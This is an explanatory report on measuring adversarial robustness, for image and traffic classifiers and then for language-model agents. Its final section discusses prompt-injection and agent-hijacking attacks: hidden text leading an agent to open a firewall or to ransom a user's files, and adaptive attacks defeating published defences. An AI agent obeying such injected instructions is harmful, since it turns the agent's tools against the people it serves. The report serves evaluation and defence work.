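Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest limit and last at the largest, though all three limits are within the range researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of limits, there can be data and two classifiers for which one classifier ranks higher at every limit in one set and lower at every limit in the other.

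Which model appears more robust can also depend on how distance is measured. One comparison tested a model trained against changes measured by straight-line distance and another trained for several distance measures at once. The first was more robust when no single input value could change by more than 2/255, but less robust when the limit was a straight-line distance of 0.1. Both limits are typical of the literature.

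A model can also fit the test limit too closely. On two datasets, the curve bent at about the limit the developers had used in training. This could mean training had moved the model's mistakes to just beyond the limit, where a test at that limit would not find them.

Risse and colleagues drew their curves using PGD and one other attack, so stronger attacks could move the points where the curves cross. For the traffic classifier, the horizontal axis could be the number of extra packets or connections, which an operator can relate to what an attacker might do.

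Reporting results for only one limit was common at the time. Of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 did this.

### When the test set is lucky

The decision tree also shows that measured robust accuracy can depend on which inputs are tested. Suppose the attacker can change a flow by at most 0.75. The 12-second, 7-kilobyte flow is robust because padding can take it only to 7.75 kilobytes, but a similar flow of 7.5 kilobytes isn't, because the same padding takes it to 8.25. If the test set happens to contain the 7-kilobyte flow rather than the 7.5-kilobyte one, the tree looks safer than it is.

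Calzavara and colleagues call a model resilient on an input if it is robust on that input and no allowed attack changes its answer on any nearby input. If "nearby" means within 0.5, the tree is robust but not resilient on the 7-kilobyte flow.

One experiment tested how much luck matters by replacing every input in a test set with a random nearby one and repeating this 100 times. For seven ordinary trees trained on breast-cancer data, clean accuracy varied between 94.1% and 95.6%, while robust accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%. These were exact calculations, so the differences did not come from a weak attack.

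Resilience can also reverse a ranking. The table compares two single trees on the breast-cancer data, with a smaller neighbourhood.

| Tree | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Training for robustness | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The tree trained for robustness looks better on the original test set but is more vulnerable on inputs close to that set. An exact test on the least favourable nearby inputs gave the same 79.3%, so the drop isn't caused by an overcautious proof.

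Resilience corrects for lucky sampling near the test inputs, but the score depends on the size of the neighbourhood the tester chooses. It also provides no information about traffic unlike anything in the test set, such as flows from a new video-call service.

### Changes an attacker could really make

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) used a standard image attack against a classifier of malicious web domains. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the altered inputs were impossible. In one, a single computer had made 233.56 connections, yet the average per computer was 59.94, when it should have equaled the total.

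Correcting the inconsistent values afterwards ruined the attack, and only 2 of 412 altered inputs (0.5%) still fooled the classifier. A tester could have taken this as evidence of excellent robustness.

FENCE keeps the values consistent throughout the search. At each step, it picks the feature whose change would help the attacker most and recalculates any features that depend on it. If the total change is too large, it tries a smaller change. FENCE succeeded 98.3% of the time, so the image attack had given almost the right success rate, but only by using inputs that could not exist.

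Consistent values may still be hard for an attacker to achieve. In one successful example, FENCE raised the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. A real attacker would have to wait for the domain to age or find an old one. Chernikova and Oprea point out that testers can forbid such changes.

They also attacked a classifier that uses summaries of each minute's connections to detect botnet traffic, which comes from infected computers under an attacker's control. The attacker could add connections but not remove any. Adding 12 connections was enough to make malicious activity look benign, and at a distance of 16 the attack succeeded 99% of the time. A second classifier, which read connections one by one, failed every time at a distance of only 2. Both attacks only required sending some extra traffic, so the distances are a poor guide to the attacker's effort.

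Adversarial training with FENCE reduced the attack's success rate against the domain classifier to 16.5%. This is promising, but Chernikova and Oprea used the same attack for training and testing. A different attack might succeed more often, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* warns that adversarial training does not transfer across threat models.

### Random noise and the worst case

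Some robustness tests add random noise instead of searching for the worst change. They measure probabilistic robustness:

probabilistic robustness of *x* = probability that the model still answers *y* after a random change within the limit.

Probabilistic robustness can be much higher than worst-case robustness. In the decision tree example, with a limit of 1.05, a random change to the 12-second flow pushes its size above 8 kilobytes only about 2.4% of the time. The flow's probabilistic robustness is therefore about 97.6%, but an attacker who knows the tree can evade it every time.

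Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared the two measures on 229 models. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for one type of network, with noise on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Still right with noise up to 0.03 | Still right with noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
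| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| On the worst of several random changes (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

All four models look excellent with a little noise, but three have no robustness against AutoAttack. PGD results for the CVaR model would also have been misleading, as its accuracy was 42% after 10 steps and 33% after 20.

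Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to noise as well, but this depends partly on how they count. Their noise columns include only images that the model got right before the noise was added, so they don't reflect adversarial training's lower clean accuracy. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the model gets right both before and after the noise. By that measure, ordinary training does better for noise up to 0.03 (92.6% against 83.5%), and adversarial training does better for noise up to 0.12 (79.5% against 44.6%).

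Zhang and colleagues justify their method by citing another paper's view that a wrongly classified input should have a robustness of 0. But counting such inputs as 0 would keep them in the total, whereas PRBench leaves them out.

Noise tests are useful for studying faulty sensors or poor connections, where nobody chooses how the input changes. A security dashboard should label their results separately from robust accuracy.

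### What to show beside the number

Here is an invented entry for the traffic classifier:

| Item | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|
| Result | 62% of malicious flows still detected under attack (an upper bound) |
| Threat model | The attacker knows the model and can add packets or up to 12 connections, but can't remove any |
| Attack | A gradient attack that keeps features consistent, and a random search adapted to this model |
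| Budget | 1,000 steps and 5,000 queries per flow |
| Sample | 1,000 malicious flows from November 2026; margin of error ±3 points |
| Date of test | 1 December 2026 |
| Model version | 14 |

The result covers only malicious flows because their senders are the ones trying to evade the classifier, and missed attacks barely change overall accuracy.

The margin of error, which would be about ±10 points with 100 flows, reflects only the choice of flows. A better attack could lower the result by far more. Shortcuts in testing can also shift a figure slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack, and its results were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench.

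The date of a robustness measurement matters because attacks improve and take less effort over time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences. The models tested included Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models now exist, so an old robustness score may be easier to overturn.

The version number recorded with a robust accuracy result has to match the model in use, because each retraining can move the boundary between malicious and benign inputs. After retraining, the dashboard should mark the old result as out of date until someone repeats the test.

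## Do scores that need no attack predict resilience?

Several scores that estimate a model's robustness without attacking it agree well with attack results in the studies that introduced them, but most of those studies compared few models or used weak attacks. No such score can yet replace an attack test, though a sudden change in one may be a good reason to run the test early.

Developers want scores that need no attack because attack results go out of date whenever someone retrains the model, and strong attacks take a lot of computing time to repeat. For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) needed about 150 GPU hours to train 100 image classifiers and 1,810 to attack 25 of them with three methods. An attack-free score also doesn't depend on which attack the tester chooses, but it can also take long to compute.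 Dong and colleagues needed 12 GPU hours to compute one such score for one network.

### Clean accuracy

Most dashboards already show clean accuracy. Two studies of ImageNet classifiers reached opposite conclusions about whether it also predicts robustness.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested eight networks with error rates between 25% and 43%. They used 10,000 images that all eight classified correctly, and three attacks that take little compute. Each attack picks a direction from the gradient at the original image, then moves the image in that direction until the label changes. Changing the label generally took larger changes to the image for the more accurate networks. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel value was 1 for VGG-16 and 9 for the more accurate ResNet-152.

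Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks with stronger attacks that recalculate the direction at every step. These succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so the researchers compared the smallest changes that worked. They found a trade-off, which they summarised in a formula:

smallest change = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062,

where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, with an error rate of 43.1%, this gives 0.038. For NASNet, the most accurate network at 17.3%, it gives 0.011.

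The formula is weaker evidence than it looks because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks, those on the frontier, where no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises among networks selected this way, since any network beaten on both measures is excluded. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is not on the frontier, was one of the most vulnerable networks even though it was only 59.1% accurate. The formula also predicts that an attacker doesn't need to change the input once the error rate drops to about 12%, so it can't hold for much more accurate networks.

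Attack strength could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a deep network's nearest mistake is at a distance of 2, but the direction that looks best from the original image doesn't reach a mistake until 9. A low-compute attack that follows this direction gives a distance of 9, while one that corrects its course gives a distance closer to 2. If this happens more often in deeper networks, which also tend to be more accurate, the low-compute attack makes more accurate networks look more robust.

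The choice of models matters too. Both studies included AlexNet and networks from the VGG, Inception and ResNet families, but Su and colleagues also tested others, such as NASNet and the small MobileNets. They found that deeper ResNets were slightly more robust when they measured the largest change to a pixel, which fits the earlier result. Comparing AlexNet with NASNet suggests the opposite. Among other differences, Rozsa and colleagues used training images, while Su and colleagues used validation images and mainly tried to force a particular wrong answer. Neither study isolated the cause of the disagreement.

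How developers trained a model matters far more for a dashboard than either trend. On RobustBench, an undefended network has slightly higher clean accuracy than the top defended one but no robustness.

### CLEVER and other gradient bounds

If a classifier's scores change slowly around an input, an attacker has to move the input a long way to change the answer. CLEVER turns this idea into a number:

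CLEVER score = the smaller of (margin ÷ steepest slope) and *R*.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. The steepest slope is the largest gradient of that margin within a distance *R* of the input. Suppose the traffic classifier gives a flow a score of 5 for "malicious" and 3 for "benign", and the steepest slope nearby is 4. The margin is 2, so the attacker has to move the flow by at least 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 to change the prediction.

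The CLEVER score would be a guarantee if it used the true steepest slope, but it uses only an estimate. CLEVER takes gradients at many random points near the input and applies extreme value statistics to estimate the maximum. An older method multiplies the maximum amplification of each layer. This needs no sampling, but the result is usually far too pessimistic. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give a factor of 1,024, even if no change to a real input is ever amplified that much.

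Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input value before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The output is then flat almost everywhere and jumps at the rounding points. Random samples almost never land exactly on a jump, so every measured gradient is zero and the network looks extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very short ramps makes the function meet CLEVER's mathematical conditions, but samples still rarely land on a ramp. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can cause the same problem by accident, and the CLEVER score does not show when this has happened.

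CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the score is for people who can see inside the model, and who can therefore keep the rounding step when calculating the output but ignore it when calculating the gradient. They tested this on 100 images with DenseNet-121. For the class the network ranked second, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. Compressing the images as JPEGs gave 0.115.

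This fixes the problem when the tester knows which step is hiding the gradient. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. His objection about unnoticed failures still stands, and it would apply to the company's traffic classifier if that classifier were built from decision trees, whose gradients are zero nearly everywhere.

The gap between CLEVER and real attacks also varies between networks. In tests by Weng and colleagues, attacks needed an average change of about 1.5 times the CLEVER score for DenseNet-121, but four to five times the score for a small network on CIFAR-10. Two networks with equal CLEVER scores could therefore differ considerably in robustness. Still, the CLEVER scores that Su and colleagues calculated for their 18 networks, using 100 images, showed the same trade-off along the frontier as the attacks did. That suggests CLEVER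 can roughly rank ordinary networks that don't hide their gradients.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It is modeled on code coverage, which software engineers often use to measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Some researchers hoped that networks tested and retrained for high neuron coverage would be more robust.

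Dong and colleagues checked this with 25 metrics on 100 models. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and C&W, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. They compared the metrics using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

Kendall's τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, in about 64% of network pairs, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score. Most other kinds of coverage had either a negative correlation with robustness or no significant one. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness. One likely reason is that a few inputs can activate most neurons, so coverage is high for both robust and fragile networks.

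However, Dong and colleagues measured robustness with CLEVER and the layer-by-layer bound, not with attack success. Their study therefore shows that coverage disagrees with two other attack-free scores, one of which can be badly wrong. Correlations in the GoogLeNet family were also often the opposite of those in the LeNet and VGG families. The study still provides no good evidence for using coverage as a robustness score.

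### Distance to the decision boundary

The most direct measure of robustness for one input is its distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. For a correctly classified input, this distance is the minimum perturbation from the previous section. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, but every prediction already provides the logit margin, which is the gap between the model's two highest class scores.

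Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked when the logit margin can stand in for the true distance. They call a model margin-consistent if both measures rank all inputs in the same order. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack limit, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates robust inputs from vulnerable ones.

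They then tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench. For each of 10,000 test images, they used the FAB attack to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. The correlation between this distance and the logit margin was as high as 0.86. If that figure is a Kendall's τ, the measure they describe for this purpose, the logit margin ranks about 93% of image pairs correctly. To check the distances, they compared the robust accuracies these implied with AutoAttack's and found average differences of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

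This is good evidence, but it concerns inputs to one model. Logit margins can't be used in the same way to compare models, because doubling all of a model's class scores doubles every margin without changing any decision. A team also needs attacks to check whether its model is margin-consistent and to set the threshold. After that, attacking a small part of the test set can be enough to estimate robust accuracy, so repeated tests would need much less computation.

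A live dashboard could use small margins to flag decisions that a slight change to the input would overturn. But a large margin doesn't show that an input is unaltered, because an attack can also make the model confident in a wrong answer.

Two of the tested models had much weaker correlations, and both came from research on training methods that enlarge the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues partly restored the correlation by training a small add-on that uses the network's internal features to estimate that distance.

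Larger margins may not always help a model on new data. Adversarially trained models are often much more robust on their training data than on test data. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested at large scale whether measures of margin, smoothness and flatness track this gap in diverse settings. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) takes those results, along with an earlier study's, to imply that enlarging the margin beyond some point may make robustness generalise worse. Even a measure that predicts the gap perfectly would not show how robust a model is, because a model with 30% robust accuracy on both training and test data has no gap.

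### ROBY and feature clustering

Other scores measure how a network arranges inputs by their learned features just before its final layer. If inputs of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, an attacker might have to change an input more to move it into another class.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, turned this into a score. For each pair of classes, their algorithm calculates

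ROBY = spread of class 1 + spread of class 2 − distance between their centres,

where a class's spread is the average distance of its inputs from its centre. The algorithm then rescales the results and averages them over all pairs. Suppose malicious flows lie 2 units from their centre on average and benign flows lie 1 unit from theirs. If the centres are 5 units apart, the result before rescaling is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. If they are only 3 apart, it is 0. Lower values are meant to indicate more robust models. (The paper's written formula replaces each spread with a compactness measure that rises as the spread falls, which would reward scattered classes. The algorithm has the sensible version.)

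Chen and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three datasets and attacked them with PGD. The Pearson correlation between ROBY and attack success, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was between 0.89 and 0.98. Computing ROBY took about 1% as long as running the attacks.

On all three datasets, ROBY ranks the ten networks in the same order as the attack does. On CIFAR-10, the order matches even for two networks with attack success rates of 55.04% and 55.08%, a difference of a few images in 10,000. Such exact agreement is surprising, so it would be worth having another team repeat the experiment.

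The attack may also have been weak. PGD with a limit on the largest change to any pixel succeeded on only 39% to 89% of images for the undefended CIFAR-10 networks, while strong attacks at the usual limits succeed on almost all of them. If the stated settings use the same units, each step was also twice the total change allowed, so the attack could not make small corrections. ROBY may therefore be partly predicting how well this version of PGD works rather than how robust the networks are.

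A more serious problem appears when Chen and colleagues add adversarial training, which normally makes a large difference to robustness. These are some of their CIFAR-10 scores:

| Network | ROBY after ordinary training | ROBY after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.348 | 0.357 |
| AlexNet | 0.485 | 0.407 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The average score across all ten networks improved by only about 0.02, and MobileNetV2's got slightly worse. The undefended ResNet101 scores better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks. A team choosing a model by ROBY alone could easily pick one with no defence.

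In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tested a simple measure of class overlap on 12 ImageNet networks. Like ROBY, it uses distances within and between classes. It explained only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27) in how well the networks handled blur, noise and other ordinary damage. This suggests that distances between classes can be a poor guide to robustness, though it doesn't refute ROBY, because the two formulas differ and ordinary damage isn't an attack.

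Ho and colleagues had more success with clustering. They let two algorithms group the images by their features, without using the labels. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. If a group contains 90 benign flows and 10 malicious ones, for instance, its purity is 90%. The score is

clustering score = purity from method 1 × purity from method 2 ÷ clean accuracy.

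AlexNet scores about 0.09 and DeiT-S, a newer type of network called a transformer, scores about 0.71. On damaged images, AlexNet kept 36% of its clean accuracy and DeiT-S kept 71%. Across the 12 networks, R² between score and resilience was 0.87 for ordinary damage, 0.66 for the DeepFool attack and 0.44 for FGSM. The attack figures are for moderate attack strengths. The correlation was weaker when attacks were so weak that every network did well, or so strong that every network failed.

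Some of this agreement may come from clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone has an R² of about 0.71 with robustness to ordinary damage, as calculated from the published results. Clustering therefore adds less than it appears to from the 0.87. Ho and colleagues do not make the same comparison for the attacks.

### Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how quickly a model's predicted probabilities can change when someone moves the input slightly in the worst direction. They calculate this from the Fisher information matrix:

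*F*(*x*) = sum over classes *k* of *p*ₖ × (∇ₓ log *p*ₖ)(∇ₓ log *p*ₖ)ᵀ,

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The sensitivity at *x* is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. With two classes it simplifies to

sensitivity = *p*(1 − *p*) × (length of the gradient)²,

where *p* is the probability of one class and the gradient is that of the difference between the two class scores.

The researchers average the sensitivity over many inputs, or average its reciprocal, 1 ÷ sensitivity. They compared both versions with 20-step attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks:

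| Network | CW attack success | PGD attack success | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Average of 1 ÷ sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.39% | 96.97% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| ResNet18 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| VGG16 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

The reciprocal version gives the same order as the CW attack (also called C&W), but neither version matches PGD's order. Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD results because the training and test attacks differed, but a real attacker can use an attack that the developers did not train against.

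Training ResNet18 on CW examples cut its average sensitivity by 66% and lowered CW's success rate from 93.64% to 29.60%, but PGD still succeeded 86.67% of the time. An operator who saw only the sensitivity score might wrongly think the model was now fairly safe.

The paper also reports Pearson correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the new score and one based on the Lipschitz constant, another measure of how fast outputs can change. Both scores come from the model's gradients, so some agreement is expected, and the correlations are not independent evidence about resilience to attacks.

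The new score was also not consistently faster than the attacks in the main speed test. On ResNet18, the version that uses the model's gradients took 3.2 times as long as PGD. A version that needs only the model's outputs was a little faster than PGD on ResNet18 but slower on ViT-B-16. Zhang and colleagues say their metrics are "not intended to replace" attack-based ones. They present the metrics as a way to investigate why a model is vulnerable, a more modest claim that fits their evidence better.

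### How a high correlation can mislead

Chance can strongly affect results from small samples. A score unrelated to robustness would rank four networks correctly one time in 24. Zhang and colleagues made four such comparisons (two versions of the score against two attacks), so such a score could have up to a one in six chance of matching perfectly at least once. With 12 networks, an R² of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.80. Even that range is valid only if the networks are independent, but several in the clustering study are larger and smaller versions of the same design.

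Comparing a score with weak attacks can make the score look more accurate than it is. If a network hides its gradients, CLEVER may overestimate its robustness and a simple gradient attack may fail on it. The two measurements then agree, although the network is vulnerable. Adding more such networks would raise the correlation without making the score more accurate. A fairer test would use strong attacks adapted to each model, including some that don't use gradients.

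A score can also work for models from one training recipe and fail for others, as ROBY seems to. Research on ordinary generalisation, meaning how well models do on new data without an attacker, has found the same problem. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures in many settings and found none that worked in all of them. Some looked good on average because the average hid the settings where they failed. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) likewise argues against relying on any single measure for both clean and corrupted images.

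The correlation may collapse once developers try to improve the score, a case of Goodhart's law. The score can be very easy to improve without making the model more robust. Suppose a two-class linear model has a score difference of 2 and a gradient of length 1. The attacker has to move the input by 2, and the Fisher sensitivity is about 0.105. If both class scores are multiplied by 10, the model makes the same decisions and the attacker still has to move the input by 2, but the sensitivity drops by a factor of about 500,000, to 0.0000002, because the model is more confident.

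This can happen without developers intending it. Ordinary training often makes models more confident, and averaging the reciprocal lets a few extremely confident predictions dominate the score. That may help explain VGG16's very high score in the table. In another of the paper's comparisons on CIFAR-10, VGG16 scores 1.04, the worst of the same four architectures, though the two comparisons may use differently trained versions.

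This trick doesn't work on CLEVER, because multiplying the class scores changes the margin and the slope by the same factor, but a rounding step can still make its score misleading. The two margin-trained models with weak margin consistency are a milder example from real research. Their developers tried to increase the distances to the boundary, and the logit margin became a worse guide to those distances.

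### Which scores have the best evidence

This table ranks the scores by the strength of the evidence that they predict robustness to attack, with the best-supported first:

| Score | What the researchers compared | Measure of robustness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Inputs to adversarially trained CIFAR models | FAB attack | Correlation up to 0.86, weaker for two models |
| CLEVER | 18 ImageNet networks | Iterative attacks | Similar trend along the frontier |
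| Feature clustering | 12 ImageNet networks | DeepFool and FGSM | R² of 0.66 and 0.44 |
| ROBY | 10 networks on each of 3 datasets | PGD | Pearson correlation of 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Fisher information | 4 CIFAR-10 networks | CW and PGD | One version matches the CW order, neither matches PGD |
| Clean accuracy | 8 and 18 ImageNet networks | Cheap and iterative attacks | Opposite conclusions |
| Neuron coverage | 100 networks on 2 datasets | CLEVER | Kendall's τ of −0.16 to −0.29 |

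The logit margin comes first because the researchers checked it against a strong attack on models that differ in robustness, but it ranks inputs rather than models. For comparing models, CLEVER has the clearest theory and the most informative criticism, so testers know when to distrust it. ROBY is below clustering, despite its higher correlations, because it barely changes when a model is adversarially trained. Ho and colleagues did not test clustering on adversarially trained models, so clustering might fail in the same way.

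A company could test a score on its own models before putting it on a dashboard. It might train 20 versions of its classifier, some with adversarial training and some without. It could then attack them all with its best adaptive attack and check whether the score identifies the versions that resist best. If it does, the company could calculate the score after each retraining and repeat the full attack test early when the score changes sharply. It would still need to run the full test on a fixed schedule, because the score may stay steady while robustness falls.

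Most of these scores would not work for a traffic classifier built from decision trees. CLEVER and Fisher information need useful gradients, while ROBY, clustering and neuron coverage need a neural network's internal features or neurons. That leaves clean accuracy, which is poor evidence of robustness, so a company using such a classifier would do better to spend its computing time on attacks that need only the model's predictions.

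## What changes when the model is a language model or an agent?

Measuring a classifier's robust accuracy requires a defined set of changes the attacker may make and a correct label for every input. A language model usually has neither, because both the attacks and its answers are free text. Testers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their stated goal. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, how good the attacks are and who decides whether one worked.

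### From a distance limit to a judge

Testers of image models often allow only small changes to colour values, but text has no equivalent limit. Changing one word turns "block this address" into "allow this address", while a complete rewrite can keep the same meaning. In a prompt injection, the attacker often writes the whole message, so there is no original to compare it with. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

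An agent, a model that acts through tools, can also do more harm. Suppose the company's language model, which summarises suspicious connections, becomes an agent that can close alerts and edit firewall rules. A sentence hidden in a web request, which could previously cause a misleading summary at worst, could now cause the model to open the firewall.

A program can check whether a firewall rule changed, but it can't easily check whether a summary would mislead an analyst, so a person or another language model has to judge that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 models that used both kinds of check. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid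 the attack from the user. An attack counted only if it passed both checks.

### Rates per attempt, per target and within *k* attempts

A target is one goal in one setting, such as getting the company's agent to open a particular port. Testers can count successes in several ways:

- rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- rate per target = targets broken at least once ÷ all targets
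- rate within *k* attempts = targets broken at least once in *k* attempts ÷ all targets

Unlike a count of blocked requests, these rates come from tests in which every input is an attack.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attack attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 attempts, that chance is 99.4%. If the chance per attempt is only 0.5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 39% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 1,000.

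The rate per attempt can therefore be low even when the rate per target is high. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and a little over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. But according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), each of the 22 models failed at least once on every kind of behaviour tested.

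### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that all targets are equally easy to break. If they aren't, the same average rate can lead to very different results. Here are three invented models, each with an average success rate of 5% per attempt:

| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target falls 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
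| Half the targets fall 10% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One target in 20 always falls, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Real results show this kind of clustering. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts. If participants had divided these evenly among the 37 targets, and every target had been equally weak, they should have broken about 30, but they broke 13. Participants chose their own targets, so uneven effort may explain part of the gap.

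Repeating one attack also differs from trying a new one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of repetition on agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that attacks across five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and that the average rose to 80% when testers repeated each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have had little or no chance of success in some cases.

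Attack success rises more steeply with the number of queries in Gray Swan's benchmark, built from its 2025 competition. With one query, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, most models did so for close to 100%. The benchmark has many attacks for each behaviour, so an attacker who fails with one can try another. Each attack had also already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse at first.

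Learning, by contrast, raises the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against some models suddenly became more frequent, apparently when participants found a working approach and reused it. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

How many attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the operator. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has a chance *d* of getting the attacker blocked for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens, then

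chance of eventual success = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

The attacker succeeds 21% of the time when *d* is 20%, compared with 84% when *d* is 1%. An attack indicator that misses most attempts can therefore still help a great deal, if somebody acts on it and the attacker can't return under another name.

### When testers write new attacks

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are old. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks unusually well. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

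The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings, which the testers had not designed them for. A company can't assume that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of its internal systems.

CAISI also warns against relying on the average across tasks. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent carried out some tasks far more often than others. Running a malicious script had a high success rate, and the consequences were serious because the script could do almost anything on the user's computer. An average that gives this task the same weight as a harmless email is a poor measure of risk. The company could instead show a separate rate for each action its agent can take, with the firewall edits at the top.

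Low success rates for old attacks can also overstate the robustness of defences that developers add to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the prompt injection defences, a standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive attack exceeded 95% on both. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none.

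This closely resembles the history of image defences, and some of the same researchers took part. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, so the results don't show how much harder each defence makes an attack. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks and warn against ranking the defences by these numbers.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

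In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

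Dziemian and colleagues found much the same when they analysed a competition with newer models. The correlation between a model's score on a test of difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, that result is compatible with anything from capability improving robustness fairly strongly to capability reducing it slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

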